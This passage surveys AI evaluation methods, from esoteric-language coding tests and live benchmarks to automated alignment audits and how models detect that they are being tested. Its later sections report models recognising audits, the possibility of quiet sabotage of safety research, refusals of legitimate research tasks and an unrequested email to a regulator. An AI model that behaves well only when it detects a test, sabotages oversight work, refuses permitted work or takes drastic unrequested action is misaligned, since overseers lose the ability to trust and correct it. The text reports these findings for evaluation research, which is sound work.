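The line from Recht and colleagues predicts 64.4% accuracy on the new ImageNet images. The ResNet lies on that line, and CLIP is almost 6 points above it, which is its effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, CLIP leads the ResNet by 51 points. But CLIP was trained on images from the internet, which is full of cartoons and tattoos, so ImageNet-R is a shift for the ResNet but probably familiar to CLIP. In a 2024 experiment, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed such images from a large web collection before training CLIP models on it. These models did much worse on artistic depictions, so a large part of CLIP's success on them came from training on similar pictures.

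This matters for the claim that a model has learned to handle new kinds of input, though hardly for someone who wants to classify cartoons. An evaluator without access to the training data can support that claim only indirectly, for instance by testing on items written after the model's training ended or on material that is rare in public sources.

### EsoLang-Bench

EsoLang-Bench relies on the rarity of its programming languages. Sharma and Chopra took 80 standard programming exercises, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and asked models to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single symbol. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect. A solution had to pass all six of its test cases.

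Sharma and Chopra counted labelled repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to estimate how much of each language the models had seen. They found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. They argue that companies have no commercial reason to train models on esoteric languages. The best models solved all 80 exercises in Python. The best result in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved any exercise in these languages beyond the easiest quarter.

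This is good evidence that ability in Python did not carry over automatically, but weaker evidence about why. The languages are rare, and their inventors also made them hard to use. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge both causes, and the drop from 100% to 11.2% can't separate them. The measure of rarity is also rough. Another version of the *EsoLang-Bench* abstract says the languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python, while the GitHub counts give a range of about 340 to 62,000. Sharma and Chopra attribute the total failure on Whitespace partly to its extreme rarity and group Befunge-98 with the less rare languages, but they count 125 repositories for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98.

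A follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), soon got different results when it gave the same exercises to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code as often as they liked before submitting it, and could submit up to three times per exercise. The study left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly.

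| Language | GPT-5.4, best result in the original study | GPT-5.4 as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

Running the code was only part of the explanation. The original study had already let models revise a program up to five times after seeing its errors, and in an early trial reported on the *EsoLang-Bench* project page, the coding agent Codex scored 13.8% on Brainfuck. In the follow-up, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. For example, after one 1,884-character program written directly in Brainfuck failed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck exercises instead of 79.

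These agents had turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure. It defeats a test of whether a model can write Brainfuck itself, but it is a sensible solution if the aim is to see how an agent handles a strange language at work. Sharma and colleagues have the second aim. They don't claim that the languages are formally out of distribution, because they can't inspect the training data.

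The test still separated the agents well for that purpose. Six agents scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of repairing Python software, but their average scores on the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. The order also changed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came fourth on SWE-bench Verified and last on the esoteric languages. Some reordering is unsurprising with only six agents and such small gaps on the Python test, but Kimi's result fits Hardt's concern that language models' ranks depend on what each was trained on.

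## Tests that are generated or renewed for each use

ImageNet, HANS and EsoLang-Bench are fixed lists, which leaves them open to contamination and repeated tuning. A designer can avoid this by testing each model on items created after its training ended. These items can come from recent publications, templates, puzzle-generating programs, games between models, or models that write questions.

### Problems newer than the training data

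Programming contests publish new problems every week. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 of them from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded when each was published. A model solves a problem if its program passes every test, about 17 per problem on average. Evaluators can restrict the score to problems published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

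The dates can also reveal contamination. A DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's scores fell starting with problems from November 2023, its stated cutoff.

A drop at the cutoff is not proof, because the contests may have become harder at the same time. A model whose training data ends before both periods can serve as a control:

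effect of contamination ≈ drop of the suspected model − drop of the control model

GPT-4 Turbo is a good control because the training data of the version tested ended in April 2023, before the first problem was released. Its scores did not change drastically from month to month. The scores of DeepSeek and GPT-4o dropped mainly on LeetCode problems and stayed fairly level on AtCoder problems. The most likely explanation is that their training data contained old LeetCode problems.

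The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. Claude 3's training data ran until August 2023, yet its scores show no clear drop at that point. Its developer may have removed the contest problems from the training data, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. *LiveCodeBench*, an encyclopedia-style entry on systems-analysis.ru, notes that a published cutoff may also cover only the first stage of training.

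A live benchmark also needs someone to keep adding problems. According to the same entry, the latest public release as of July 2026 had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. A model with more recent training data could have seen all of them. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard updated that September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5%, and the tenth model scored 87.9%. With about 1,000 problems, a score of 90% has a standard error of 0.9 points, so many of these models are hard to tell apart. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the test is saturated. Adding new problems of the same difficulty would have dealt with contamination, but the test would still have become saturated.

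*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 18 tasks based on recent mathematics contests, news articles, film synopses, datasets and research papers, along with harder versions of older tests. In one task, a program adds spelling mistakes to the abstract of a new paper, and the model must correct them without changing anything else. A program can score every question against a known answer. The team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month and to keep the new ones private for a month. By 2026 the test had grown to 21 datasets, according to *Position* (2026).

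LiveBench's "recent" contest questions were up to 11 months old, however, so a newly trained model could have seen the originals. The team changed the wording and the order of the answers to reduce this risk.

In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues proposed using each test only once. Every six months, their program turns new research papers into multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the sentences of a passage and asking for the original order. After testing the models, the team marks the questions as expired and publishes them so that outsiders can check them. Later leaks do no harm because the questions are not used again.

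### Templates with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates. As *LPDS* (2026) describes them, each template specifies variables, constraints and a step-by-step solution, while names and numbers can vary. In a simple template, a girl might buy x boxes of y pencils and give z pencils away. She has xy − z left, under the constraint that z can't exceed xy.

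A template with five numbers, each with 100 possible values, has 100⁵, or ten billion, instances. A model that had memorised a million of them would have covered 0.01%. Constraints rule out some combinations but usually leave far too many to memorise. However, the same formula solves every instance of a template, so a model that learned 100 formulas, one for each template, could answer every question GSM-Symbolic can generate.

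In 2024, most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original problems, although the strongest lost little. Other versions changed the problem itself. *Reason from Future* (2025) explains that two sets added one or two conditions that the solution had to take into account. Another set added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. One such remark was that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. These remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

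With only 100 original problems, small drops are hard to distinguish from noise. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and altered problems and found a statistically significant difference for 40% of the models. Google's Gemma-2B fell from 19% to 12%, but a score of 19% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.9 points, and the drop was not significant after correcting for the testing of many models. Some scores on the altered problems differed by up to 27 points from those reported in 2024, probably in part because the original study did not specify the exact version of each model it tested.

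Newer results suggest that superficial changes matter mainly for weaker models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems. The stronger models handled most changes in format and wording, and only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the problems contained distracting information. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three small models still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K.

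*INDUCTION* (2026) renamed the symbols in 30 logic puzzles. Gemini 3 fell from 40.0% to 33.3% and GPT-5.2 rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a change of two puzzles each. Thirty puzzles are too few to rule out a modest effect, but neither model depended heavily on the original names.

### Puzzles with computed answers

A program can also generate puzzles and compute the answers. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, built generators for 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku. Published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, *BeyondBench* works as follows:

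1. The generator picks a puzzle's size and contents at random.
2. A solver finds every valid answer. If there is none, the program discards the puzzle.
3. The program estimates how long a full solution would be and makes the puzzle smaller if the solution would exceed the model's output limit.
4. The model answers, and the grader accepts any answer on the solver's list.

The length check matters for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs take 255. Without the check, a model could fail because it ran out of space.

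Srivastava and colleagues say each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible puzzles, too many to memorise. But that count includes puzzles that differ only superficially. Labelling the three pegs with different letters multiplies the number of Tower of Hanoi puzzles by 15,600 but doesn't change how to solve them.

The best evidence that models can't look up BeyondBench's answers is that web search added at most 1.5 points on its hard puzzles. By comparison, web search raised GPT-5's score on AIME 2025, whose questions are public, from 68.4% to 85.7%. Srivastava and colleagues also argue that fixed benchmarks exaggerate reasoning ability, because models that score over 90% on GSM8K get only about 50% on generated tasks. This is weaker evidence, because GSM8K's school word problems require different skills from generated tasks such as Sudoku.

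Access to tools changed the ranking. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 66.8%, below the 76.0% scored by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. With tools such as a calculator and code execution, GPT-5 averaged 83.6%. Code execution alone raised its accuracy on full-size Sudoku from 12.3% to 67.2%. A model that can write and run programs can often answer any question that a program can, so a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which tools the model had.

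For the main results, every model received puzzles generated from the same seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. This makes the comparison fair, but the team published the seed and the code, so anyone can recreate the test. That removes part of the protection that a generator provides. Future evaluators would need to choose a new seed and keep it secret until they have tested the models.

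### When practice on a generator counts as learning

Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 puzzles from one seed and tested them on puzzles from another, to see what happens when a developer trains on the generator's output. The table shows results for two of the models.

| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | GPT-OSS-20B before | GPT-OSS-20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
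| Easy | 61.6% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| Medium | 30.3% | 68.4% | 63.4% | 81.4% |
| Hard | 16.4% | 28.6% | 52.1% | 66.8% |

The study reports that training raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 36.1% to 57.4%, although the post-training scores in its table average 62%. Both figures are higher than the 53.4% scored by Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times larger that had not been trained on the puzzles. Using a fifth of the training puzzles produced more than half of the reported gain.

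Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the benchmark resists gaming, because training the same model on GSM8K's test questions raised its score to 99.1%. They also claim that scores on hard puzzles level off at about 40% to 45% even after extensive training, but GPT-OSS-20B reached 66.8%. Training on the generator raises scores less than memorising a fixed test does, but it can still put a small model ahead of a much larger one.

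Whether practising on generated problems counts as gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure, as it did with the coding agents that generated Brainfuck. A model that practises on generated sums and then adds new lists correctly has learned to add, so Srivastava and colleagues count such practice as genuine learning. But they also present BeyondBench as a test of reasoning, and practice may raise the score without improving reasoning on other problems.

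Two results suggest that training on one kind of problem carries over only partly to others. When the share of hard training puzzles rose from a third to 56%, Qwen2.5-7B's gain on hard puzzles grew from 12.2 to 14.8 points, while its gain on easy ones shrank from 27.6 to 18.2. A version of Qwen2.5-72B specialised in mathematics also scored about 5 points lower overall than the general version.

An evaluator can keep some generators private to test whether practice on the public ones carries over. If that practice also improves scores on private generators with different rules, the model has learned something more general. If only the public scores rise, they are still good evidence of skill at those tasks, but not of general reasoning.

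### Games between models

A test can have models compete against each other instead of answering set questions. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models with anonymous labels play a game inspired by the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately in pairs, make a case for staying in the game and vote to eliminate someone. The two finalists then make a last appeal, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A model cannot memorise the right moves, because they depend on what its opponents do.

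Murphy rates the players with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Chatbot Arena's Bradley-Terry model to more than two players. Each model i has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning a game is

Pr(i wins) = λᵢ / (sum of the skills of all seven players)

After 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 had the highest estimated skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. Against six average players, each with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 48% of its games (5.64/11.64), while an average player would win 14%.

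These ratings have no ceiling, since a better model can always beat the current leader. But they are only relative, because doubling every λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They can't show whether the leader is good at persuasion or merely better than the rest, and they would stay the same if all models improved equally. Keeping old models in the pool at least shows how far new ones have pulled ahead. Murphy notes that the ratings could also stop separating the best models if progress levelled off and those models beat each other about equally often.

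The ratings also depend on who else is playing. Eliminated models from a finalist's own provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than those from other providers. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the latter could be chance. A provider with many models in the pool may therefore get extra votes, and Murphy acknowledges that the rating formula ignores this. The rules also stay the same when the opponents change, so a developer could train a model by having it play thousands of games, which raises the same question as practising on a puzzle generator.

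### Questions written by models

Language models can write questions on subjects that have no template or solver. AutoBencher, introduced in 2024 by Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues at Stanford University, treats this as a search problem. The designer specifies that the test should cover important topics, be difficult, distinguish between models and reveal something that existing tests don't. A writer model proposes topics and writes questions, other models answer them, and the writer uses their scores to propose harder topics. The search found, for example, that Google's Gemini Pro did surprisingly poorly on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism.

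The model that writes the questions needs some advantage over the models it tests, or it could not reliably write correct answers to questions they get wrong. AutoBencher gives it a Wikipedia article that the other models don't see for factual questions, and lets it run code for mathematics. The designer can keep the search from drifting into trivia by restricting it to important topics, using measures such as how often people view their Wikipedia pages.

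Even with these controls, the writer can misread its source or ask an ambiguous question. A search for low scores favours topics with such mistakes, as adversarial filtering does, so people still need to check the final questions.

A test written by a model may also favour other models from the same family. Related models often learn from similar data, so they may share the writer's knowledge, its interpretation of ambiguous phrases and its errors. They would then lose fewer points when the answer key is wrong. The test can also put a family at a disadvantage if the system uses one of that family's models to search for difficult topics. To measure both effects, an evaluator could have models from several providers each write a test, give every test to every model and check whether models do unusually well or badly on tests written by their own family. Source documents make shared errors in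 the answer key less likely, but the model writing the test still selects the questions.

### What renewal costs

A new version of a test may be harder or easier than the last. Over LiveBench's first two updates, the average score of models tested on every version fell by about 1.2%, while their ranking barely changed (rank correlation above 0.997). But the second update replaced only 132 of 1,000 questions, so the high correlation is weak evidence that rankings would hold in a version with entirely new questions.

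White and colleagues took the falling scores as a sign that the test was getting harder, but scores would also fall if the new questions were less contaminated. Testing models whose training data ended before both versions could separate the two explanations, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo for LiveCodeBench. Until someone does this, it is safest to compare models only within a release, since each release has a fixed set of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page. This means re-running older models after each update. White and colleagues planned to limit the leaderboard to 50 models to keep this affordable.

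LiveBench's designers deliberately make it harder over time by replacing the easiest tasks as well as the oldest. They aim for the top models to get roughly 30% to 70% right on each task. This delays saturation, but the best score could stay at 65% for years while models improve a great deal.

Liang and colleagues face a similar problem when they compare a model's public and private results to measure how far public benchmarks overstate its ability. They can compare six-month periods only if they calculate the measure from ranks and keep the same set of models. If they calculate it from accuracy, they can add new models, but only within one period.

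Every new item also needs a correct answer. LeetCode keeps its official tests hidden, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that produce test inputs. If these inputs miss an unusual case, a faulty solution can pass. Jain and colleagues also left out problems with more than one correct answer, because their grader could not handle them.

Automatic generation and scoring narrow what a test can cover. BeyondBench leaves out word problems. White and colleagues acknowledge that LiveBench can't include requests with no single correct answer, such as "write a travel guide to Hawaii".

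## Open-ended tasks and simulated scenarios compared with real use

If a person or another model judges the answers, a test can include the open-ended requests that LiveBench has to leave out. Such scenarios are useful mainly because they resemble real use. Researchers have recently begun to measure how closely, by checking whether models can tell the tests from real use and whether test results from before a model's release match its behaviour afterwards.

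### Advice for people on Reddit

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *TuringAdvice*, had models advise people who had posted their problems on the discussion site Reddit. One round of the test works as follows:

1. The organisers collect 200 popular requests for advice from the previous two weeks, on subjects such as relationships, law and computer trouble.
2. They take the human reply with the most votes, and each model writes a reply of its own.
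3. Three crowd workers read the request and both replies, without knowing which is which, and choose the more helpful one. The majority decides.

A model whose advice was as helpful as the top human reply would win 50% of the comparisons. The table shows results for requests from October and November 2020.

| Source of the advice | Preferred to the top human reply |
|---|---|
| Second-best human reply | 41% |
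| T5, trained on Reddit advice | 14.5% |
| Grover-Mega, trained on Reddit advice | 4.5% |
| GPT-3, without extra training | 4.0% |
| Copying the top reply to the most similar old post | 4.0% |
| Stock phrases chosen by topic | 2.5% |

T5 had already outscored people on GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, and had been trained on about 600,000 pieces of advice, but it still misread simple situations. For example, a manager in New Jersey asked whether an employer could ban eating indoors during the pandemic, and explained that the job required staying on the property for the whole shift. T5 generated a reply asking if there was a reason the manager couldn't leave the property, although the manager had already given one.

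Zellers and colleagues had built SWAG and HellaSwag, and they now doubted that anyone could filter every shortcut out of a multiple-choice test. Their argument starts from how little information a label contains. An efficient model keeps only as much about the input as it needs to predict the answer, so it minimises

I(X;A) − β·I(A;Y)

Here X is the input, Y the answer and A the features that the model extracts. I is the information two variables share, and β sets the weight given to accuracy. I(A;Y) can't exceed H(Y), the information in the answer, which for three equally common labels is log₂3, or about 1.6 bits. A give-away word can supply much of that, and training then does little to make the model understand the rest of the sentence. A paragraph of advice contains far more information, and many paragraphs can be equally helpful, so a few cues are not enough to produce a helpful one.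 Using new requests each time also prevents a model from memorising the test.

This argument covers what the model has to write, but not how the answer is graded. Each comparison still ends in a win or loss, and a developer who trains a model on these verdicts can find cues that please the judges, such as length or a confident tone. Since 2020, training on people's choices between answers has become a standard step in building chatbots, and it can lead to problems like the one Chatbot Arena had with Llama 4 Maverick. The crowd workers in TuringAdvice also weren't the people who needed help, so they couldn't find out whether the advice worked. Zellers and colleagues considered posting the models' advice on Reddit, but decided against it because someone might act on harmful advice, believing that people had endorsed it.

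### GDPval: professional work

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts judge professional work through blind comparisons. Theტasks cover 44 occupations in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within these sectors, the chosen occupations pay the most in total wages and involve mainly computer work. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An average task takes an expert seven hours.

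For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with the human expert's. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The work was unlabelled, but some models were still recognisable because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

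The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human product in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025 the figure under discussion was 70.9%, which Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, examined in a comparison that included GPT-5.2. Counting ties in the model's favour raises such figures. If a share t of comparisons end in a tie, a model exactly as good as the experts gets

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

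When ties count as wins and make up 10% of comparisons, equal quality gives a score of 55%. If GPT-5.2's 70.9% includes ties, equal quality would require 42% of comparisons to be ties, so GPT-5.2 was probably ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that the public leaderboard reports wins with and without ties.

Progress since then is harder to follow. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a version of the test, GDPval-AA, as an additional evaluation outside the company's main index.

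Presentation accounts for part of the score. A general instruction to check the layout and correctness of files raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text and 48% on PowerPoint files, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause of the difference. Clients care about layout too, so a better-looking file is a real improvement, although it doesn't show better professional judgement.

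GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most real work. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the model delivers its work once, without asking questions or getting feedback. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context. The tasks exclude work that depends on private data, company software or talking to coworkers.

*The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) examined whether business departments used OpenAI's most capable models more when those models improved on GDPval tasks related to their work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a positive correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between them. With so few departments, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 15% of the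 time even if usage and GDPval improvement were unrelated. Usage also depends on price, habit and company rules, so the result is weak evidence either for or against GDPval.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by their share of GDP. They expect the best models to matter mostly in a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and built an alternative test around those. GDPval's tasks suit someone who wants to know how models perform on office work in general, but a customer deciding whether to pay for the strongest model may learn more from the narrower test.

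### Scenarios run by a model

Judging a finished product can't show whether an agent would lie, hide a mistake or exceed its authority along the way. To look for such behaviour, developers and government institutes use automated audits, in which one model creates a situation for another. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. An audit has these steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes the kind of situation to create and the behaviour to look for.
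2. The auditor, a language model, writes the opening instructions for the model under test (the target) and defines tools for it, such as email or a file system.
3. The auditor plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor invents the result.
4. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several scales, including how concerning the target's behaviour was.

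In a simulation, no real emails are sent, so researchers can safely create situations that would be dangerous or rare in practice. But the auditor model has to make up the entire workplace. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that, without enough guidance, the auditor could define suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results and write messages unlike a real user's.

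A target that detects that a scenario is simulated may behave better than it would in real use, which makes a clean transcript less reassuring. It may also behave worse, doing something it would refuse to do if people could get hurt.

### Two measures of evaluation awareness

The simplest measure is verbalised awareness, how often a target mentions in its answers or written reasoning that it may be in a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) recount an earlier study in which some models did this in 17% to 21% of audits. They treat verbalised awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

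The measured rate of verbalised awareness also depends on how much of the model's reasoning researchers can see. Souly and colleagues found none in GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning. The rate also depends on which version of a conversation is counted. If the auditor returns to an earlier point whenever the target becomes suspicious, the final version will look more convincing than the audit as a whole. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate figures for the last version, for any version and for the average.

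To measure the realism win rate, researchers show the target model an audit transcript and a transcript of real use and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. This is closer to an upper bound on the model's awareness of being tested, because a model that can spot a fake when asked to compare two transcripts may never consider whether its task is real while working on it.

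A simple model helps to interpret these rates. Suppose the target recognises a share d of the audits with certainty and guesses on the rest. The win rate is then

w = (1 − d)/2

so d = 1 − 2w. A win rate of 10% corresponds to recognising 80% of audits, and one of 26% to recognising 48%. Real judgements are less clear-cut, but the formula shows that a win rate well below 50% can still be a large improvement.

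The rate also depends on which transcripts of real use the audits are compared with. Ahlqvist and colleagues mainly used 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats with ChatGPT. Many audits are about sabotage or fraud, so a target could distinguish them from these chats by subject alone, even if the auditor simulated its scenario realistically.

### Is it the task or the surroundings?

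Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute separated these two causes. In their scenarios, the target assists with research on AI models inside an AI company, for example by creating training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. A target that objected to the goal could quietly do bad work. To make the setting more realistic, the team imitated the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

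They then collected transcripts of their own staff using Claude Code, had a model summarise the task in each, and ran those tasks in the simulated version. Because the tasks are the same, a target that can tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones must be noticing something in the surroundings.

| Transcripts compared | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ordinary tasks and real use | Surroundings | Targets were near chance; the best was right 62% of the time |
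| Sabotage scenarios in the improved simulation and in the original Petri | Surroundings | Sonnet 4.5 found the original more test-like 74% of the time |
| Simulated sabotage scenarios and real use | Surroundings and task | All the targets still picked out the tests more often than not |

An accuracy of 62% corresponds to a realism win rate of 38%. Most of the remaining suspicion in the sabotage scenarios therefore came from the task. When the targets explained their choices, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject.

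More realistic tool results won't stop a model from suspecting a test when the request itself is unusual. If companies rarely ask a model to change how its successors behave, such a request is good evidence of a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion distorts the result less if the same request would also cause it in real use, since the model would then be equally suspicious in both settings. That requires the test to contain the same mix of tasks as real use, but a search for rare dangers needs a very different mix.

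The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic judge flagged a few transcripts, but all of those that people checked were false alarms. This is only moderately reassuring, because a model that would sabotage research only when sure it wouldn't be caught would probably have behaved well here. The audits did predict refusals in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the simulated research, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice in the team's real work, once when someone asked it to format descriptions of the scenarios. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation.

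### Making audits more realistic

In September 2026 Ahlqvist and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from the UK institute and Anthropic, tried to improve what the auditor does at each turn. Their method, critique refinement, uses further copies of the target as critics:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target explains what makes the draft look like part of a test.
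3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts at every turn, put each through two rounds of criticism and entered the resulting drafts in a knockout contest. The table shows the results on up to 149 seed instructions. The share of audits recognised was calculated from the simple model above.

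| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Implied share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 80% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 72% → 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 96% → 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 98% → 88% |

Every target found the new audits harder to recognise, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still identify nearly all of them. Relying on what a target writes about being tested can make this problem look smaller than it is. In a separate experiment with 11 rounds of criticism, Opus 4.7's average score for verbalised awareness fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, which would suggest that the problem had almost disappeared, but the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%.

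The win rates may be slightly too high. The target chose the most realistic drafts, and another copy of it judged the finished transcripts, so the auditor may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked these judgements against people's. They also point out that a target acting as critic could try to influence its own audit, although they saw no sign of this.

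### Using a real coding program

A target can also recognise a test by its tools. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore ran some targets inside a real coding harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and passes its commands to the computer. They used Claude Code for Anthropic's models and the equivalent programs for OpenAI's and Google's. Their software, DISH, intercepts the messages between the program and the model, so the auditor still controls what the target sees.

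On 24 coding scenarios, the real harness raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the other four targets reached no more than 3% with it. Adding critique refinement gave the best result for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. With so few scenarios, only the harness's gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The harness alone didn't reduce verbalised awareness.

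The team started audits with the first message from 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session, so that differences in task couldn't explain the result. Even then, the best single method left the win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In a similar comparison with older models, Souly and colleagues had got a win rate close to chance. This suggests that a simulation good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next, but it doesn't prove that newer models are better at noticing artificial surroundings, because the two studies used different transcripts and simulations.

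### What realism costs

The critics' advice sometimes led the auditor away from what the researcher wanted to test. When GPT-5.5 was the target, the score for how closely audits followed their seed instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1, a larger drop than for the other three targets. The cause was GPT-5.5's criticism. Only about 9% of its comments mentioned the goal of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic, the audits again tested what the researcher intended. The win rate also rose among audits that had stayed on topic, so the method did more than replace difficult scenarios with harmless ones.

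The refined audits also found different misbehaviour. The original audits often stated a harmful request openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the refined audits, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's behaviour was less concerning in the refined audits. Much of its bad behaviour in the original ones was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios where there was clear wrongdoing and it had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had nobody else to turn to. The refined audits rarely created that situation. Readers therefore can't tell from a change in the score whether the target had behaved differently because it thought it was being tested or because the refined audits put it in different situations.

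Ahlqvist and colleagues also spent a similar amount of computing power on longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30 and many restarts. The longer audits produced more concerning worst-case behaviour than the refined audits. But even the most realistic version of each conversation had a win rate of only 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. They prefer longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, and refinement when there is reason to think a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test.

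### Replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of users doesn't need to invent a typical situation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses old conversations to forecast the behaviour of a new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
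2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Use a model as grader to count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The sample left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models in their own software, and conversations with attached files.

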